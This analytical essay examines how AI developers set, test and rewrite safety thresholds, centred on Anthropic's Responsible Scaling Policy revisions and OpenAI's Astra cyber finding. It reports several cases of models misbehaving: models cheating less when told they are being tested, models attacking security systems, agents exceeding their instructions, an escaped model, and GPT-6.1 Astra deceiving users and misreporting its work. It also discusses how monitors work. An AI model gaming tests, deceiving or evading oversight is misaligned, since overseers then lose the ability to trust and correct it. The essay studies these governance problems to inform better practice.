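| Look | z-score needed to stop | Chance of a result this extreme if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
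| 2 | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

An ordinary 5% test requires 1.96, so the early looks cost the researchers very little at the end.

Most large trials also have an independent monitoring committee, which sees the results for each group while the company and the doctors running the trial do not, so people with a stake in the outcome can't choose a flattering moment to stop. In a trial of the heart drug propranolol in 3,837 people who had survived a heart attack, the difference in deaths passed the ordinary 5% level at the second of seven planned looks. It didn't cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary until the sixth, in October 1981, when the committee recommended stopping about nine months early. The drug did save lives, so waiting harmed patients on placebo. Partly for that reason, committees treat boundaries as strong guidance rather than binding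 rules, and many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

An AI developer can mislead itself by retesting. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold, but each test has a 20% chance of passing it anyway. If the team can adjust the test and rerun it up to five times, and reports the first pass, the model has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of passing, assuming the runs are independent. The developer can prevent this by writing down beforehand how many runs it will do, how it will combine the results and who will read them.

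The comparison with drug trials has limits. A drug stays the same throughout its trial, but developers keep changing a model while they test it. They also have to replace tests that models have learned to pass, often when a particular model is already waiting for release.

### The shortfalls of 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and disclosed several shortcomings in its testing. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also changed its tests of how well models work autonomously without amending the policy that named them, which could be read as a breach.

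Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, the techniques used to get a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These techniques can make a large difference. For example, a model that solves a task on 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer in its policy, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous.

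Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk, and missing a deadline by three days hardly matters. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months, so that teams would not have to rush. For the missing buffer, it noted in the policy that its methods could not yet give confident predictions. Both reasons are sensible, but in both cases the company changed the requirement to fit its practice, and drift in a test would look the same. For the weak elicitation, it instead started tracking the gaps systematically.

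### The zone of ambiguity

In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, although its tests could not establish whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, so in effect it applied a "cannot be ruled out" trigger.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It therefore could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. It had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its precaution protected the public in the meantime, but it found that its own uncertainty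 was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

The same uncertainty now affects judgements about the next threshold up, for novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic made the same judgement, again "with some uncertainty". In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic gave a more specific reason for the same verdict, saying that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below the threshold.

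When the company is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold for known weapons, it treats the model as having crossed it, but it has so far treated models it was unsure about as below the threshold for novel weapons. The practical difference is smaller than the difference in findings, because the company kept its expanded biological safeguards on these models.

### The Opus 4.6 survey

The ability to automate research was even harder to test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company's threshold was fully automating the work of one of its entry-level, remote-only researchers. Models had already reached the top scores on most of its automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how the survey worked.

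The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The other 15 respondents had ended up choosing the lowest option, a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same if all 15 had thought the chance was 40%.

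METR also criticised the survey's framing. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and asked them about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could push the results in one direction, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, made a similar complaint about groupthink and social pressure in a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

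METR still agreed that the risk was very low. But it relied substantially on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic didn't have the evidence from public use when it made its decision. Its conclusion was probably right, but the test behind it was too weak to have revealed a mistake.

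Anthropic had partly avoided the problem by promising to act as if its later models had crossed the threshold. Crossing the threshold meant Anthropic had to write a case explaining the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6 "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments". This is a good way to handle doubt when the consequence is a document, but it would be much harder to do if the consequence were a pause.

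### The motive not to declare a crossing

The more it would cost a company to declare that a threshold has been crossed, the stronger its motive not to. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *p* that its model is over the threshold. Declaring a crossing costs it *c*, and releasing a model that really is over the threshold would eventually cost it *L*. If it considers only its own interests, it declares a crossing when *pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*. If *L* is 100, the company declares a crossing when the probability is above 5% if the consequence is a set of filters that costs 5, but only when it is above 60% if the consequence is a pause that costs 60. So even if the policy requires a declaration whenever a crossing "cannot be ruled out", the company declares one that triggers the pause only when it thinks a crossing is more likely than not.

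Honest people can still misjudge whether a threshold has been crossed. They ask for a second opinion on a finding that would stop the company's work, but accept a convenient finding after the first test. Setting a severe consequence in order to be safe may therefore make people less likely to trigger it.

Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because a biased judgement looks the same as an honest one when the evidence is ambiguous. This pressure doesn't always determine the outcome. In August 2026, OpenAI declared that it could not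 rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, although OpenAI attaches its heaviest consequences to that level.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to make honest findings easier to report by reducing their consequences. Anthropic's rewritten policy calls for regular reports on the level of risk, whatever it is, and attaches fewer burdensome consequences to the findings. The drawback is that an honest finding may then change very little. Williams and Freund doubt that a report in which a developer admits unacceptable risk but defends a release would alarm people as much as a pause. A developer could instead attach small consequences to a series of warning levels, so that no single finding is very burdensome, but somebody still has to decide when the last and most burdensome level applies.

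Another option is to have someone else assess the results, as in a clinical trial. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's rewritten policy required outside review only under narrow conditions, which left the company largely "grading its own homework". Two months after the rewrite, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Outside reviewers have rarely had the independence of a trial committee. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the Opus 4.6 finding, although it redacted nothing. METR hopes to limit such powers to redactions in future. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to a closer arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good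 Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the project but pointed out that it fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

Independent evaluation also doesn't help much if the tests are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain and relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Evaluators whose tests can't set an upper limit depend on the company for much of their evidence, whatever their contract allows them to publish.

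### When models suspect a test

All three triggers rely on the assumption that a model behaves in a test much as it would in real use. By late 2026 there was good reason to doubt this. Anthropic reviewed transcripts from its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, using tools that inspect a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little indication of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

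A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers just one task, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

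Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its results improved substantially when it was told the test's correct purpose and fell when it was told a wrong one. This is consistent with the cheating experiment, because the line that peralice added also disclosed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

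These studies measured how models behave, whereas most capability thresholds concern what models can do. The studies don't show that any model has hidden an ability to help make a weapon. A model that did hide one would not set off a "has the capability" trigger, or a warning level that relied on the same tests. If the trigger is instead that the capability "cannot be ruled out", the possibility that a model is hiding it counts against the launch. But if developers can never rule out hidden abilities, every new model will reach this threshold, and it will no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

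Stricter statistics can't solve this, because a larger trial reduces random error but not the bias that arises if a model consistently does worse when a task looks like a test. Developers need a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison with real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of training and internal use alongside conventional tests. Monitoring can reveal how a model behaves in real work, but it produces evidence only once people are using the model. Ordinary office work is also unlikely to reveal how much the model could help someone make a pathogen.

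## What a crossed threshold makes a developer do

Suppose the developer with the ambiguous biology trial concludes that it can't rule out meaningful help to novices. If its policy is to keep such a model off the market until filters work, the launch stops without a further decision. If its policy is that senior staff will review the risk, the launch goes ahead unless somebody at the review stops it. A consequence is automatic if the work stops when nobody makes a further decision, and discretionary if the work continues.

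The automatic consequence of crossing a threshold can be added safeguards rather than a long halt. In 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and released the model. Making the consequence automatic matters most when it is expensive, because people meeting to decide are then likely to find reasons to carry on.

### Limits at a nuclear plant

American nuclear power plants have faced automatic consequences for crossing safety thresholds for decades. Under 10 CFR 50.36, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, every reactor's operating licence includes technical specifications. These include limiting conditions for operation, which are the lowest levels of equipment performance that safe operation requires. If a reactor no longer meets one of these conditions, the operator must shut it down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit. If the time allowed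 for that action runs out, the operator must shut the reactor down.

At the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, each reactor has two emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling systems if outside electricity fails. Under the plant's specifications, operators had ten days to repair a broken generator. After that, they had six hours to stop the nuclear reaction and 36 hours to reach a cold shutdown. In December 2016, one of Unit 3's generators failed during a routine test, and the repair would take much longer than ten days. To keep the reactor running past the limit, the plant's operator needed permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which extended the limit to 21 days and then to 62.

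The reactor stayed on, so even an automatic consequence can be postponed. But shutdown was the default, and the company had to persuade an outside body before the deadline. The time limit also caps the extra risk from any one breakdown. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing a generator raises the chance of a severe accident from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 10,000. Running for ten days in that state adds a risk of about 1 in 400,000, and running for 62 days adds about 1 in 65,000, so anyone asking for the extension has to justify a sixfold increase in the added risk.

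The rule is stricter about safety limits, which protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Commission agrees. Operators can depart from the specifications in an emergency only if this is immediately needed to protect the public, not to avoid losing revenue.

An AI developer can copy the default, the deadline and the outside approval for a restart, but it can't always get such a clear test result. A diesel generator either starts or doesn't, and operators test it on a schedule set in the specifications, whereas two biologists can read the same trial and disagree.

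### The halt in OpenAI's framework

Among the large developers' thresholds, OpenAI's Critical level is the closest to the nuclear model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI has committed to halt further development if it finds that a model has either capability.

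The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A separate clause requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI also decides what is sufficient. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse that decision, but no outside body has to approve a restart.

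When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. Its examples of safeguards were for models at High, the level below. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, argued that the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had committed to stopping at Critical but had not published its conditions for starting again.

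### Astra reaches the threshold

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company's systems. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, and resumed them one workload at a time as it added controls.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development that had no part in the incident. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

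In line with its framework, OpenAI responded before it had established that Astra had crossed the threshold. It had promised to start work on safeguards once a model looked likely to cross a threshold, and to add protections during development for models it forecast would reach Critical. However, it did not stop all development of Astra. The halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies a standard, so the company could set new requirements and continue any work that met them. Outsiders can't tell whether all work on the model ever stopped, even for a day.

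OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error with rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that had not yet moved to more secure systems. New monitoring took about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covered.

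The monitoring came with a rule that resembles a nuclear time limit. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". Anyone who wants to continue therefore has to show that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to raise each alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting the activity, so an agent might run for about an hour before anyone stops it. The rule still relies on people to act, and OpenAI did not say what would happen if they didn't.

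On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one expert-led test, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before the announcement.

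The same announcement declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 56% of the time, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI gave no pass mark for either test, so a reader can't tell whether it would also have released a model that refused 80%.

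OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra later in September. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would initially get its most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI also set monitors to stop potentially unauthorised actions automatically, and warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's responses therefore become less automatic as more is at stake. Software can stop a single task, staff have half an hour to clear an alert about a training run, and the company's leaders decide whether a whole model goes ahead.

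### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that during the summer its agents had acted beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Within hours it paused training of its latest models, as Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported. It was the second such halt in three months. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that nobody outside the company could check. (OpenAI has also said that it will press for common international approaches to when development should slow or stop.)

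Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and the other of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

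On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also published early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would make stopping the default, because a run without the documents could not continue. But OpenAI called full safety cases "aspirational" and was still writing the framework that would turn the idea into a rule.

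### Whether a written threshold covered deception

Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said GPT-6.1 Astra had "not met its safety threshold", in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. If "threshold" means a published limit with a stated consequence, the Preparedness Framework did not contain one for deceiving users or exceeding instructions. Its three tracked areas all concern what a model can do rather than what it tends to do.

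The framework mentions deception in two places. One is a list of "research categories", areas that OpenAI studies but has not given High and Critical levels. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked area and tends to undermine its safeguards, for example by deception, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would work anyway. The other is a list of possible arguments that a model won't cause severe harm on its own, including that it shows "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming and that it consistently follows instructions. Lying to a user to appease them counts as evidence against the claim that it consistently follows instructions.

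These clauses probably applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, because it succeeded a model with Critical cyber capabilities. They gave OpenAI a written reason to worry about the test results. But they set no score at which deception becomes unacceptable, and OpenAI describes the lists as illustrative. A developer also needs to establish only "one or more" of the arguments, so the framework would have allowed a release if OpenAI had found monitoring or restricted permissions sufficient.

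OpenAI's second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, leaves it to the Preparedness Framework to define the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The company may also have had an unpublished limit. In August it wrote that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and in September it referred to strengthened alignment "thresholds". If it had set the threshold scores for GPT-6.1 Astra before testing, a precommitted threshold did stop the model, but only people inside OpenAI could know that. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said outsiders needed a way to determine how OpenAI had made it.

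### OpenAI's November account of its safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage of a model's use. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and after public release it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. These safeguards are layers of protection and do not include a threshold that triggers a particular action.

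Without a precommitted threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is keeping to its standard for honesty. For example, a developer might shelve one model for misreporting its work, then a few months later release another that also misreports its work in some tests.

The second model's faults may be less serious, or the developer may have accepted a fault it would have rejected earlier. A published limit on misreporting would let outsiders tell the difference.

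### What caused the restraint

The table lists OpenAI's main acts of restraint in this period, with the reason it gave for each.

| Restraint in 2026 | Main reason | Did a published threshold call for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, after the July incident | The incident | No |
| Pause of Astra work without stronger controls, 7 August | Possible Critical cyber capabilities | Yes |
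| Largest training run on hold until 28 August | The incident and the Astra finding | In part |
| Restricted cyber access to Astra, September | Confirmed Critical cyber capabilities | Yes, but OpenAI chose the form |
| Pause in training, 25 September | Agents exceeding their instructions | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 28 September | Deception and exceeding authorisation | No specific one |

The case that precommitment worked rests on how OpenAI handled Astra. The company had described the danger in writing more than a year earlier, without knowing which model would pose it. When the test results arrived, staff already had a category for offensive hacking ability and did not have to argue about whether it was serious enough to matter. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day, imposed its strictest controls on Astra, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. It credited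 the framework with guiding its response, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the framework required the slowdown.

Not every developer paused after an incident. By August, all the major AI companies had reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. This is weak evidence that the threshold had an influence, because the companies' incidents and safeguards differed.

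The case for fresh judgement rests partly on timing, since OpenAI first halted development in July, before the Astra finding. At a security conference earlier in the week of the announcement, one of its technical staff said the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI's explanation also changed. On 18 August it gave both the incident and the possible crossing as reasons for the slowdown, but on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. The written threshold also did not prevent the incident. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

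The September decisions support this reading more strongly. OpenAI paused training and gave up a planned launch, although no published threshold specifically required either. Its leaders were evidently willing to stop when they saw a problem. A company that strictly applied only the Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds might have released GPT-6.1 Astra.

The two readings are compatible if the incident and the threshold explain different parts of OpenAI's response. The incident probably explains when OpenAI slowed down and why the slowdown reached beyond Astra. The threshold explains why Astra got stricter treatment than other models, even though Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI might have responded to the same test results with fewer controls or a shorter delay if the incident had not happened. It would probably still have paused some training without the threshold,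 but it would have had less reason to single out Astra or to announce its doubts before it was sure.

OpenAI's judgement in September is also weak evidence of what it would decide in calmer times. Both decisions came within about three months of a notorious security failure, while lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. Organisations often tighten their standards after an accident. NASA accepted eroded O-rings during a run of successful flights, whereas OpenAI had no comparable quiet period in the second half of 2026.

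## How thresholds are rewritten

OpenAI wrote its own Critical threshold, so it could have raised it in August 2026 instead of applying it to Astra. A company that sets its own limit tends to keep to it only while doing so is less of a burden than changing it. Suppose the burden on the deciding group would be 20 points for delaying a launch and 5 points, in embarrassment and staff time, for amending the threshold. The group will amend it. If the burden of amending were 30 points, the group would accept the delay, although the threshold's wording is the same in both cases.

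Congress changes the US debt ceiling whenever federal debt reaches it. It first capped the total debt in 1939, at $45 billion. Since 1960 it has raised, extended or redefined the limit at least 78 times, under presidents of both parties. The most recent increase, in July 2025, raised the limit by $5 trillion to $41.1 trillion.

Congress decides on taxes and spending separately from the debt limit, so by the time the federal debt reaches the limit, the government has already promised the money. Keeping to the limit would mean not paying somebody. Hardly anyone in Congress wants that, so everyone expects an increase.

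In 2011 Congress didn't raise the US debt limit until the day the Treasury expected to exhaust its borrowing authority. Republicans obtained spending cuts in return, a ratings agency downgraded US debt, and government auditors estimated that the delay added about $1.3 billion to borrowing costs that year. The limit gives bargaining power to whoever can block an increase, but it doesn't cap the debt. A safety threshold can similarly fail to constrain a company if crossing it triggers a consequence the company would never accept. Staff will then expect the threshold to be amended and stop preparing for the consequence.

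### Anthropic's eight revisions

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. The October 2024 version already required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company must also log every change and publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice.

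The log makes it possible to sort the changes, although some could go in more than one column.

| Version | Stricter | Looser | Clarified, or direction unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards; outside expert input | Ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers safeguards automatically; less frequent testing | Tests no longer fixed in advance |
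| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Security standard covers fewer insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports that also cover internal models; public safety goals | Commitment to pause removed; strongest security becomes a recommendation | Company plans separated from advice to the industry |
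| 3.1, April 2026 | | | AI research threshold reworded; freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | | | Threshold for novel weapons reworded |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Company must disclose when it redacts a report | Fewer staff may see unredacted reports; AI research threshold narrowed | Several reviewers may share a report |

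Five of the eight revisions made something stricter and five made something looser. Apart from the new thresholds, most of the stricter rules concern what Anthropic must disclose and who may review it, while most of the important looser ones concern what it must do when a model becomes dangerous.

The change to testing in version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows why it is difficult to sort revisions into stricter and looser ones. The original policy named its tests in advance. The new one required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. That is stricter because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, but it also lets them choose the tests later. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

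Anthropic's own descriptions of its policy changes are not a reliable guide. It introduced version 2.1 as an update that "clarifies" which thresholds required stronger safeguards. But the update also dropped a promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level, a numbered set of safeguards, by the time the company had models at the level below. Anthropic dropped this promise on 31 March 2025 and activated level 3 for the first time 52 days later, without having to define the tests for level 4.

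### A footnote before the Opus 4 launch

Level 3 included a security standard meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights. The standard had always excluded one kind of thief, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working under a foreign government's control. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to protect its weights from a skilled employee acting alone. Eight days later, the company launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

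Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get one by tricking the filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) suggests another reason. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard demanded. Some thought that even technical employees with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic could probably meet the easier interpretation even without its main new control, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The amendment settled the disagreement in favour of the version that the company could meet by launch day.

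### Removing the commitment to pause

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models if its ability to build them outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. This promise later caused most of the argument about the policy. The summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

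Version 3.0 removed this language on 24 February 2026. It also moved protection against theft by governments from Anthropic's own obligations to its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund noticed some less prominent changes. The policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, without explanation. It also dropped the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, along with the duty to write a case about the risks.

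Anthropic kept the higher of its two thresholds for AI research and has since redefined it twice. Version 3.0 set it at two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. This interpretation is more demanding because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double progress. If models normally advance ninefold a year on a measure combining computing power and efficiency, they would have to advance about 81-fold in a single year to cross the threshold.

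In July, Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it much faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its normal pace without AI, and AI keeps it at that normal pace, AI has doubled the rate of progress but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might simply continue. The current text also changes the baseline from the years 2018 to 2024 to the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without major help from AI. This baseline can rise if the company attributes a recent speed-up to causes other than AI.

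If Anthropic had narrowed the definition only to avoid reporting a crossing, it would have had little reason to report one early, as it did in November. The July version took effect on the 8th, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the 15th, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. On 10 November, the company stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that the company based this statement on what it expected from future models and left out a sentence from earlier drafts stating that no current model exceeded the threshold.

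The finding also shows how much version 3.0 changed the policy. Under the old version, people at Anthropic understood that a similar finding would require security against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without stopping or drastically slowing development. Under the current policy, the finding leads mainly to more research, monitoring and reporting rather than a halt, which made it much easier to announce.

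### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI has rewritten its framework less often. The first version, published as a draft in December 2023, covered four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI rated models from Low to Critical in each area and could release a model only if every rating was Medium or below once safeguards were in place.

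In the 15 April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI dropped the two lower ratings, stopped tracking persuasion, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to the list of areas it only studies. Other changes made the framework stricter: OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own area and called for reports on whether safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked areas without arguing that it was harmless. It planned to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new criteria for a tracked area included a requirement that the harm be immediate or irreparable. Persuasion fitted these criteria poorly, because propaganda usually works slowly and people can answer it. But OpenAI introduced the criteria and removed persuasion in the same document,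 so an outsider can't tell whether the criteria led to the removal or OpenAI chose them to justify it.

The day after it published the revision, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under the new rules. It had rated several earlier models Medium for persuasion, one step below the level that would have blocked a release. But it had not reported a High rating for any model, so there is no evidence that the old rule would have stopped this launch.

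### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons for its rewrite. Its tests could not establish whether models had crossed the thresholds, governments had shown little interest in regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. For example, the research organisation RAND considered the strictest of its own security levels "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its future requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

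Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it more warmly. He thought the old policy had worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable. It had got many departments to cooperate on filters against biological misuse, which he doubted they would have done otherwise. But he thought the goals for the next levels were so far out of reach that staff could only try projects that were unlikely to work, or improve security bit by bit and hope. He said these goals also put pressure on the company not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. He compared the new approach to running a 5K, where people run faster when trying to beat their own record than when trying to beat the world record.

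He also argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and said he had expected major changes from the start. He thought "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but he did not think every policy should be hard to change regardless of the reason. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Critics objected mainly to that impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that people relied on such assurances when they decided whether to support the company or work there. He also saw a pattern, because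 people had earlier come away with the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. Karnofsky replied that such complaints probably had some truth in them, but that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

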